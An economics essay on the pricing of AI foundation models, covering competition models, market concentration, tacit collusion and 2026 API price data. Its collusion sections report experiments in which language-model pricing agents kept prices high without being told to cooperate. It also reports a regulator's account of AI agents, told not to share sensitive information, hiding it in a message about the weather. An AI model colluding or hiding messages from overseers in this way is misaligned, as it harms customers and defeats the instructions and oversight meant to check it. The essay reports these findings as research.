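*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this choice over two periods. A company builds an application on one provider's model, and a rival model appears in the second period. Working with the first model teaches the company how to adapt it more cheaply. If this experience is worth little, the provider charges a high fee from the start and lets the customer leave. If it is worth a lot, the provider starts with a low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and has a reason to stay. Keeping the customer is harder if the experience also helps with the rival's model.

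Superintelligent AI could make switching providers much easier. A new provider's model could read the customer's old instructions, rewrite them for itself and check its answers against past work. The $1 cost of switching might then fall to a few cents.

Spare capacity was the condition that AI companies most clearly failed to meet in 2026. A provider can't take the whole market by cutting its price if it has no chips to serve the new customers.

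### When firms choose capacity first

Antoine Augustin Cournot, another French mathematician, published a different model in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where customers buy everything the firms produce. A firm that produces more lowers the price for every firm, but it bears only its own share of the lost revenue. The more firms there are, the smaller that share is, and the more they produce in total.

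Let n equal firms sell Q jobs in total, with p, c and ε again standing for the price, the marginal cost and the elasticity of demand in the whole market. Suppose one firm adds jobs equal to 1% of Q. It earns p − c on each of them. To sell 1% more jobs, the market price has to fall by 1/ε per cent, and the firm loses that amount on the Q/n jobs it was already selling. The gain and the loss balance when p − c = p/(nε), or

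(p − c) / p = 1 / (n × ε)

With one firm, this formula is the monopolist's markup rule. The table applies the formula to the $2 job at an elasticity of 1.25, in a market where a monopolist would sell 1,000 jobs a day. Earnings are the firms' revenue minus serving costs.

| Sellers | Price | Jobs a day | Earnings of all firms | Earnings of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $10.00 | 1,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
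| Two, Cournot | $3.33 | 3,950 | $5,260 | $2,630 |
| Three, Cournot | $2.73 | 5,070 | $3,690 | $1,230 |
| Four, Cournot | $2.50 | 5,660 | $2,830 | $710 |
| Two or more, Bertrand | $2.00 | 7,480 | $0 | $0 |

The second firm lowers the price customers pay by $6.67, far more than any later firm does. The third lowers it by another 60 cents.

Cournot's result can hold even when firms set prices, as they do in Bertrand's model and as AI companies seem to do. *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) shows this with a model in which two firms first build capacity, then see how much the other has built and compete on price. Under fairly mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium is for each firm to build capacity equal to its Cournot quantity and charge the Cournot price.

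Suppose two providers have each rented enough chips to serve 1,975 jobs a day, and the rent comes to $2 a job. Running the chips costs only a few cents more per job, so both want to keep them busy. If both charge $3.33 a job, customers buy exactly as many jobs as the two can serve. A provider that then cuts its price has no free chips for the customers it attracts. If it instead raises its price to $4, it sells only the jobs its rival has no room for, about 1,170 a day, and its daily revenue falls from about $6,580 to $4,680.

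Renting more chips at the start wouldn't have helped either. With room for another 500 jobs a day, a provider would have driven the price down to $3.03 and earned about $80 a day less.

Kreps and Scheinkman's model fits the AI industry quite well, because providers sign for compute years before they know what they will charge. Amodei told Patel that a company first decides how much compute to get, and demand then determines how much of it goes to customers. Kreps and Scheinkman didn't intend their model to describe any real industry, though. They called arguing in the abstract over whether Cournot or Bertrand was right "witless", since the answer depends on the details of the market.

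One such detail is which customers get served when the cheapest seller runs out of capacity. Kreps and Scheinkman assume that those who value the product most buy first. According to Roerade's thesis on capacity and pricing, a 1986 study by Davidson and Deneckere found that under other assumptions, competition tends to be tougher than in Cournot's model and firms tend to choose unequal capacities.

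The price also depends on whether firms can add capacity later. *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes* (Boccard and Wauthy, 2000) lets firms produce beyond their capacity at an extra cost. The price stays at Cournot's level if the extra cost is above it, and otherwise falls to the extra cost. Suppose two providers can rent extra chips at short notice for $5 a job. The price then stays at $3.33, but if the chips cost only $2.50 a job, it falls to $2.50. A shortage of chips therefore raises costs and also makes price wars less likely, because nobody can quickly get the chips to fight one.

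AI companies can also get extra capacity by taking chips from their own research. Amodei told Patel that when demand is higher than expected, serving customers leaves less computing power for research. If an hour on a chip is worth $2.50 to a provider's research, the provider will sell that hour to customers at any higher price, and competition will push the price towards $2.50. If the hour is worth $15 to research, the provider won't sell it for $3. Valuable research therefore keeps the price of AI up even when a provider owns plenty of chips.

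Committing to capacity early can also lead to heavy losses. If the two providers overestimate demand and together rent chips for 10,000 jobs a day, they can only use all that capacity by charging $1.58 a job, which doesn't cover the $2 rent. Narayanan and Kapur describe this happening to telecommunications companies in the late 1990s. Capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and the companies lost about $2 trillion in stock-market value.

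### What a different or better model can charge

When models differ, each provider's best price depends on how readily its own customers would leave. The monopolist's markup rule still applies, but with the elasticity of demand for that provider's model instead of the whole market's. If a 1% price rise loses the provider 20% of its jobs, the best price for a job that costs it $2 is $2.11. If it loses only 5%, the best price is $2.50. A provider can therefore earn a markup even if its model is no better overall, as long as enough customers prefer that model for their own work.

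A model that is better at everything can charge more still, but the next-best model limits how much. Mahmood (2024), in *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI*, works out the limit for a user who keeps asking until the answer is satisfactory. Suppose the weaker model costs $2 a try and succeeds half the time, so a good answer costs $4 on average. If the better model succeeds 90% of the time, the user will pay up to $3.60 a try for it, because a good answer then costs the same $4. In general,

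highest price = rival's price × (own success rate / rival's success rate)

A model that is twice as likely to succeed can charge at most twice as much.

This limit is low because it leaves out the cost of checking answers. Suppose a lawyer spends $10 of working time checking each try. With the weaker model, each try then costs $12 and a good answer costs $24, so the better model can charge up to $11.60 a try. The gap between the two models' prices would be wider still if a wrong answer could kill a patient or bankrupt a company. If the weaker model never succeeds, only the value of the job limits the better model's price.

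The data from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. *State of AI* found that closed models did more of the high-value work on OpenRouter, while open-weight models handled large volumes of cheaper work. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), the cheapest adequate provider's margin varied a lot with the task and the quality the user required. A stricter requirement rules out more rivals, so a buyer who needs superintelligent work may have only one or two possible sellers even when dozens sell AI.

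Mahmood also considers two companies that each set one price for all tasks, with the newcomer choosing its price after seeing the first company's. Suppose users have equal amounts of translation and programming to do, and demand doesn't depend on price. The two models translate equally well, but the newcomer's is three times as good at programming. The newcomer can match the first company's price and win all the work, or charge three times as much and win only the programming. The higher price brings in more money, so the first company keeps the translation. If its model is only 10% better at programming, the newcomer earns more by matching the first company's price. The first company then gets nothing, because Mahmood assumes users choose the newcomer when both offer equal value.

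Being first can therefore be worthless if a rival is equal or slightly better at everything. However, Mahmood assumes that companies maximise revenue and ignore serving costs. If serving a job cost $2, the first company could at least stop the newcomer from charging much more than $2.

### How many providers the market can support

A market can support fewer firms when they compete harder on price, because each has to pay for training and research out of what it earns above serving costs. Suppose training and research cost each firm $1,000 a day in the market from the table. Three Cournot competitors can afford that, because each earns $1,230. A fourth would cut each firm's earnings to about $710, so it stays out. Under Bertrand competition, even a second firm would lose its whole investment.

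A larger market normally has room for more firms. If this market had four times as many customers and training still cost $1,000 a day, it would have room for six providers instead of three.

The economist John Sutton explained in 1991 why a larger market often doesn't have more competitors. A standard factory costs the same however many customers there are, but firms choose how much to spend on advertising and research, and they spend more when there are more customers to win. This raises the cost of competing, which keeps the number of firms down. Sutton studied food and drink companies in six countries and found that industries with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even in large markets. In our example, if providers respond to four times as many customers by spending $4,000 a day on training, there is again room for only three.

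AI training looks like this kind of cost, because companies can choose how much to spend on it, but one that spends less may end up with a worse model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year, and they argue that such growth reduces the number of firms a market of a given size can support. More capable models also enlarge the market, however, and Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell which effect would be stronger. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fiftyfold between the start of 2024 and August 2026, which means it multiplied by roughly 4.5 each year. That is faster than tripling, but the two figures cover different years, and the spending estimate leaves out most research.

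A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI doesn't fit this description, because training costs little compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On these figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion and two for $7 billion, so a second firm would add only a sixth to the cost.

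This argument leaves out the cost of the research behind the training run. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the same share applied here, the fixed cost would be $10 billion, and two firms would need $25 billion to do what one could do for $15 billion. Other firms can learn from some of that research without repeating it, so the true figure is probably between this estimate and one that counts only the training run.

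Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, they write, railways wouldn't have been much of a natural monopoly. This is a good argument that no company will keep a monopoly on last year's abilities. It is weaker for abilities at the frontier, where the work that nobody else can do earns the most.

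Markets can also start out crowded and "tip" to one or two winners. In Korinek and Vipra's account of internet platforms, many companies entered and lost money for years, until one or a few survived and could charge monopoly prices. Network effects contributed, since people join a social network because their friends are on it. These effects are much weaker in AI, because one customer gains little when another uses the same model. Goldstein and Salib add that user data matters less now that models learn by practising on problems with checkable answers.

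So far the market has moved away from monopoly. Du measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. The score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal firms to about five.

Superintelligence could reverse this through what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better internal models can build the next ones faster, so its lead grows with each generation if progress doesn't get harder too quickly. The leader could gain even if every lab sped up equally. Suppose it is always three months ahead and models get twice as good every three months by some measure, so its model is twice as good as its rival's. If AI research makes everyone's progress four times as fast, a three-month lead makes the leader's model 16 times as good, and the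 rival's model no longer does much to limit what the leader can charge.

### Will AI become a commodity?

Narayanan and Kapur think AI output is becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly by price, such as wheat or electricity. They expect its price to end up close to marginal cost. Amodei, however, told Patel that he expects three or perhaps four firms, as in cloud computing, with positive margins but not "astronomical" profits. He named Cournot's model as the reason.

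Narayanan and Kapur base their forecast on history as well as Bertrand's theory. They studied six industries that built expensive infrastructure, including railways, electricity and airlines, and found that the builders rarely kept much of the value they created. Airlines typically have net margins of 2% to 4%. If AI companies had net margins of 5% and had to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years, they would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output.

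Narayanan and Kapur also argue that cloud computing, one of their two exceptions, differs from selling access to a model. They think cloud companies earn good margins because customers find it hard to leave. The companies charge for moving data out, sign customers up to spending commitments and sell services that work only on their own systems. Customers who buy plain tokens have no such ties. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to try to create them by selling finished applications, but that would be a different business.

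Amodei disputed that models are interchangeable, saying they differ more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of programming. He also argued that high entry costs protect the existing firms. A newcomer with $100 billion to invest would have to match their expertise, and if it succeeded, the main result would be lower profits for everyone, including itself.

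High entry costs can't be the whole explanation, though. They keep the number of firms small, but under Bertrand competition two firms are enough to eliminate the profit. Amodei's forecast also depends on limited capacity or real differences between models, especially because the markup in his illustrative example is so high. He imagined a company whose $50 billion of compute for customers brings in $150 billion of revenue, a markup of 67% of the price. Three Cournot firms would get that markup only if the market elasticity were 0.5, and at an elasticity of 1.25 they would get 27%.

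Narayanan and Kapur's forecast also has demanding requirements. They regard the compute shortage as temporary and describe a time when training no longer produces much better models every few months. If chips stay scarce or one lab stays ahead, the price can remain well above cost. Patel made a related objection to Amodei, arguing that a lab earns a margin only while its model is better than the alternatives, so the lab can never stop improving it. Amodei disagreed and said that a market with few firms could stay profitable even after spending on training levelled off. In this section's economic models, Amodei is right if the firms' capacity is limited or customers still prefer different AI models, and Patel is right otherwise.

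Once there are enough chips, Narayanan and Kapur's forecast seems the better one for ordinary work that several models can do. It is less useful for predicting what happens with superintelligence, because it leaves out a sudden leap through self-improving AI, which they consider highly implausible.

Amodei raised a possible objection to his own view. If AI models can build AI models, the expertise that now keeps newcomers out might spread through the whole economy. Patel added that AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which would then be abundant, and that the field's ideas already spread unusually fast. A newcomer would still need chips, and the existing companies have already reserved huge numbers of them for years ahead.

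## Whether a few sellers would keep prices high together

In Bertrand's and Cournot's models, firms compete once. Real providers face the same rivals repeatedly, and one that cuts its price can expect the others to follow. If they all foresee this, they may all keep the price high without ever discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion, although *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) points out that it need not be collusion in the legal sense.

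### How patient the sellers must be

Suppose three providers all charge the monopoly price of $10 for the job that costs $2 to serve. Together they earn $8,000 a day above their serving costs, or about $2,667 each. If one charges $9.99, it earns almost all of the $8,000 a day until the others respond. Suppose they respond by permanently cutting their prices to $2, so that no provider earns anything above its serving costs.

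The provider therefore has to weigh one large gain against a long series of smaller ones. Let a period be the time rivals take to respond, and let the discount factor δ be what a dollar earned next period is worth today. If n sellers share a profit of π each period, keeping the price high is worth this much to each of them:

(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/n) / (1 − δ)

Undercutting brings in π once. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

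δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is one half for two sellers, two thirds for three and three quarters for four. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar earned in four years is worth 68 cents today, just above two thirds, so three sellers could keep the price at $10 even if each took four years to respond to a cut. In a stable market, then, impatience does little to stop sellers from keeping prices high together.

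### Growth, better models and secret discounts

The AI market isn't stable. If profits grow by a fraction g each period, sellers have more to lose from a future price war. If there is a chance ρ each period that a better model wipes out a seller's business, they have less to lose. Ivaldi and colleagues work out each effect for two sellers. Together, and for n sellers, they give

δ × (1 + g) × (1 − ρ) ≥ 1 − 1/n

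Suppose there are three sellers, each period is a month and δ is 0.99. With no growth and a 10% monthly chance of being wiped out, the left side is 0.89, which is above two thirds. If rivals take several months to respond to a price cut, we multiply by 0.89 again for each extra month. The result is 0.71 for three months and 0.63 for four. These sellers could therefore keep the price high if they responded within three months, but not if they took four.

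Fast growth makes collusion easier. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about 13% a month from the start of 2024 to August 2026, and profits growing at that rate would cancel out the 10% risk. But growth also attracts new sellers, who make collusion harder.

If rivals see a price cut at once and match it, the seller that made it gains almost nothing. API prices are public, and a program could check them every minute, so providers should find it easy to keep those prices high. Contracts with large customers are often private, so a provider that loses such a customer may not know whether a rival offered a secret discount or had a better model. In the standard theory of this problem, sellers have to start a price war whenever sales fall without explanation, because otherwise secret discounts would be profitable. This means price wars happen even when nobody has offered a secret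 discount.

Large contracts also make it more tempting for a seller to undercut the others. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the US government bought vaccines in bulk so that each contract was worth more and suppliers had fewer chances to retaliate against one that cut its price. A company could do the same by buying five years of AI work at once.

Quality is probably the greatest obstacle to AI companies keeping prices high together. A provider that keeps its price at $10 but releases a model that does twice as much has in effect halved its price. Ivaldi and colleagues doubt that firms can easily agree, without talking to each other, on whether such improvements count as cheating. The firm with the better product also has less to fear from a price war. Three providers might therefore keep their prices steady but still compete hard on quality.

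The shortage of chips could help or hinder collusion. A provider with no spare chips gains little from undercutting its rivals, but it also can't punish a rival that undercuts it.

These conditions determine only whether collusion is possible. Three patient firms could also charge $2 forever, and the theory doesn't predict whether they will do that or collude.

### Experiments in which AI sets the price

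Researchers have studied this question by letting programs set prices in simulated markets. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested two programs that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions are profitable. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish each other for price cuts, and then return to the high price. Critics objected that this learning was far too slow to matter to a real firm. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) reports that Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of rounds or more.

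Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told each model to maximise long-run profit, showed it the last 100 rounds and let it keep notes. GPT-4 reached high prices within about 100 rounds without being told to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high the prices went.

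Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4 choose quantities instead of prices. Two copies of the model each ran a firm and decided every round how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering costs. They saw the market price and total production but not the equations behind them. In nine runs of 300 rounds, the firms often produced far less than in the Cournot equilibrium, sometimes only half as much. Average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Cournot price, and at times the price was more than double the Cournot price. (The abstract gives the peak as 200% above the Cournot price, but the results show 200% *of* that price.) In our running example, where two Cournot sellers charge $3.33, this would mean average prices of roughly $3.70 to $6, compared with a monopoly price of $10.

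Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these results. When GPT-4 faced a program that always produced the equilibrium quantity, it found its most profitable quantity in all three runs. It did so again against a program that chose the program's own most profitable response to the previous round.

Deshpande and Jacobson also simulated five firms with market shares from 5% to 35%. Prices were 12% to 32% above the Cournot level. The four largest firms held back production, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium quantity and at times more than doubled its profit. When the researchers replaced the two largest firms, which together had 60% of the market, with programs that maximised only the current round's profit, the collusion broke down and the price fell almost to the Cournot level. Replacing only the largest firm had a smaller effect.

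*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market closer to that of AI providers, who sell similar products and set prices. In this market, the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language models that saw all past prices and set a new one every round kept prices high, so customers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. When the models saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, prices ended up near cost and customers got 95%. In a related market with differentiated goods, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the rise in prices. AI companies' API prices are public, which puts them closer to the set-up where models saw all past prices.

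### How easily the collusion breaks

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when sellers differ, mostly using versions of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
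| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Collusion broke down easily in most of these markets, but it held with three sellers, the number of companies at the AI frontier. It also held when the sellers differed in ability, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

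In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found that profits in markets with four sellers depended on which AI model the sellers used. Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly. The figure was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none of it, because they raised prices past the monopoly level and lost customers.

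If each frontier company let its own model set prices, the market would mix several models. In Lee's experiment, mixing didn't reduce collusion in general, but the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini usually set the highest price in mixed markets and earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts.

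That leniency casts doubt on whether the models were colluding as the theory describes, because the theory relies on punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found no evidence of credible threats between pairs of pre-trained pricing programs. If only habit keeps prices high, a more capable seller could undercut the others and take their customers.

### Sellers who ask the same AI for advice

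Sellers can also collude without threats when they get their prices from the same source. Cao and Hu model two sellers who ask one AI whether to charge a high or a low price. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does.

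The AI is in either a "high" or a "low" mode, and the sellers can't see which. It gives each seller advice that matches the mode with probability ρ. The AI's developer periodically retrains it on the results, which makes it favour whichever advice has earned more.

Suppose the two modes are equally likely. If ρ is 70%, sellers told to charge the high price earn 2.37 on average and those told to charge the low price earn 2.63, so retraining favours low prices. If ρ is 85%, they earn 2.62 and 2.38 respectively, so retraining favours high prices. A seller told to charge the high price has probably been matched with a rival who received the same advice, so the advice looks good in the data even though either seller could gain by ignoring it.

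For these payoffs, the threshold is a ρ of about 0.789, below which the AI always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, and the AI's starting tendency determines which one it reaches. When ρ is 0.85, an AI that starts in high mode more than about 15% of the time moves towards 85%, while one that starts below that moves towards zero. Retraining on little data at a time adds noise, which can push the AI from one outcome to the other. In simulations that started from equal odds, 15% of runs ended with high prices when the AI was retrained after every round, and all of them did when it was retrained after every 64 rounds.

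The model assumes that sellers follow the advice. In the paper's revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), Cao and Hu conclude that using different AI providers, adding randomness or ignoring some of the advice pushes the market back towards competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would presumably each ask their own model. But those models are trained on much of the same text, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can pass on pricing tendencies. The companies might therefore get similar advice even from different models.

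### What superintelligent sellers could do differently

A superintelligent seller would be better at detecting secret discounts. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (Maymin, 2026) argues that competition survives because firms lack the computing power to tell a rival's cheating from an ordinary change in demand. The proof concerns complicated markets with many products and hidden shocks. Three AI companies with public price lists are a much simpler case, and they mostly lack information about private contracts, not computing power. A superintelligent model could infer some of that information from lost sales, but a rival could use an equally intelligent model to disguise a discount as free technical help.

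Sellers might also keep prices high by committing more credibly to respond to price cuts. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) treats today's language-model sellers as following a fixed policy, but raises the possibility that more capable ones will detect defections and adapt to them. A provider could also let rivals inspect its pricing program, so that they knew it would match any cut. That would make the threat believable, so the provider would not need to carry it out.

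Greater ability doesn't determine whether sellers collude, though. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) shows that in Cournot markets, where sellers choose how much to produce, some ways of learning make collusion inevitable if sellers are patient, remember enough and observe each other with little error. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) concludes that another class of learning programs can't collude. Superintelligent sellers would probably understand both results, but their owners' aims would still matter. An owner that expects AI research to put it permanently ahead within months has little reason to protect profits it shares with rivals.

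Outsiders also limit collusion. If an open-weight model can do the job and its hosts charge $2.50, three frontier providers can't hold the price at $10. A small outsider might not matter. The 5% firm in Deshpande and Jacobson's market, for example, profited from the high price without ending it. But the many hosts of an open-weight model could together be large enough to matter. They don't limit the price of work that only the frontier models can do.

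### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally bans sellers from keeping prices high together only if they have an agreement, and there may be none if each seller's AI independently decides to keep its price high. In Britain, the ban covers agreements and "concerted practices", according to *AI and collusion* (2026), from the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Firms that break competition law can be fined up to 10% of their annual turnover. The CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination there without proving that the firms reached any understanding.

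Sellers who share an algorithm are easier to prosecute. The CMA warns that passing sensitive information through a shared pricing service can be illegal even if the firms never speak to each other. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department targeted this kind of information-sharing in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Providers that showed each other their pricing programs could face similar legal trouble.

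Superintelligent models might also make a real agreement that nobody can detect. The CMA describes an experiment in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information, learned to hide it in a message about the weather. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages, and less under regulatory oversight.

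Telling the models not to collude may not be enough. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction affected prices, but Lee cites a study of firms that set quantities, in which a ban in the instructions did not stop collusion but outside enforcement did. A regulator could instead adopt Deshpande and Jacobson's remedy, which would require the largest providers to maximise each month's profit without regard to how rivals will respond. The regulator would then have to check what a superintelligent pricing model was maximising.

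## What prices and profit margins did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices every few weeks in the second half of 2026, and on September 22 they released cheaper models within hours of each other. This suggests they were not working together to keep prices high, which they could have done by leaving their list prices unchanged.

### List prices from June to November 2026

Anthropic's models, from cheapest to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. The table gives API prices in dollars per million tokens. Input is the text a customer sends, and output is the text the model writes. A cache read is text the model processed earlier in the same job. The provider stores this text and charges much less for using it again.

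| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month offer | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
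| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| By October 7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | halved October 7 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |

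Most of these prices come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, who collected them from the companies' announcements. The prices for Sonnet 5.5 come from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. The prices for Fable 5.2 come from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and Vonk (2026), *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the same input and output prices as Woolf for the July 30 cut to Luna.

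The cheapest models got the deepest price cuts. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, but didn't cut the price of Sol, then its best model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that these cuts came three weeks after the models' release, while price cuts often come months after. Anthropic followed in October with a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

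Large customers often pay less than the list price. *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that in November Anthropic was offering some large customers discounts of more than 30%. To get the best terms, a customer had to prove that it spent a set share of its AI budget with Anthropic. Private deals like these are one obstacle to tacit collusion.

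Subscribers can also get a price cut without a change in their monthly fee. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, it kept subscription prices the same but made use of those models count less against each subscriber's allowance.

### A fixed ability, the best model and a finished job

How fast AI got cheaper depends on which price we track. For a buyer who needs only last year's ability, prices have fallen sharply. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, a rate that halves the price about once a year.

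Some prices fell much faster in September 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 at $10 and $50 per million tokens. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which it said performed at the same level, at $4 and $20. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra, which OpenAI had released 26 days earlier at five times the price. If both comparisons hold up in everyday work, buyers paid extra for the newest ability for less than a month in each case. But two cases from one month are too few to show a trend, and the first comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells both models.

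The price of the best model on sale fell much less, and at OpenAI it rose. OpenAI's best model was Sol in June, at $5 and $30, and Astra in September, at $10 and $50. Anthropic's best stayed at $10 and $50 until November, when Fable 5.2 came out 20% cheaper. Customers with urgent or valuable work could also pay either company double for a fast mode, which ran a top model at up to 2.5 times the speed.

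Most buyers care about the cost of a finished job, which depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Suppose a coding agent, a model that works through a long programming job by itself, rereads 10 million cached tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 100,000. With Fable 5, the job costs $17, made up of $10 for the cache, $2 for the input and $5 for the output. Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices but cheaper cache reads, so the job costs $9.50. With Fable 5.2, it costs $7.60.

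Woolf's estimate that Fable 5.1's cheaper cache alone cut agents' bills by at least 70% is probably too high. It relies on cache reads making up 96% to 99% of what agents spend, which seems right as a share of tokens but not of cost. In our example, cached text is 97% of the tokens but only 59% of the cost at Fable 5's prices. Anthropic said that halving the cache price of Sonnet 5.5 made most agent work about 20% cheaper, which implies that cache reads were about 40% of the bill.

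Work done by AI doesn't necessarily get cheaper when tokens do, because agents use so many more of them. The OECD brief warns that the effective cost of using AI may be rising for this reason. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many models. The average cost of a token there fell 57% from April to October, yet total spending rose. Part of the fall may come from agents rereading more cached text, which would lower the average even if no price changed.

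By June, just before the price cuts began, customers had noticed their AI bills and doubted they were getting their money's worth. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Buyers react more to prices when they doubt the value of what they are buying.

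### How open-weight models and distillation limit prices

A closed provider can charge far above cost for new abilities only until open-weight models catch up. In late 2026, that took three to ten months, depending on the test.

In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same scores. By October 2026, the best open-weight models had lost that price advantage. Moonshot charged $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the prices of GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Those prices were half those of Opus 5.5 and a quarter of what Anthropic would charge for Fable 5.2 in November. Closed models had become cheaper, while the leading open-weight models had grown very large. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra, and a model that size needs a lot of hardware even when its weights are free.

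Small open-weight models put more pressure on prices. In April, DeepSeek released V4 Flash at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output. Luna's launch prices were 7 times as high for input and 21 times as high for output. According to Woolf, a chart OpenAI published with the July cut implied that Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, at the old price. After the September cut, GPT-6 Luna was cheaper than V4 Flash for input but still more expensive for output.

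Some American companies won't send their data to China, but this only partly protects closed providers because Chinese models can also run in the United States. Sacra notes that the American host Fireworks runs Kimi K3 there and keeps none of the customer's data. The coding company Cursor built its own model on an earlier Kimi, so it doesn't have to buy everything from Anthropic or OpenAI. Since December 1, buyers have also had Amazon's Ergo, though it is further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

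Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps the followers keep up. The answers can include worked reasoning and code, and such good examples would have cost far more to produce from scratch. Providers also distil their own models to make small, cheap versions.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. In a report quoted in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary customers.

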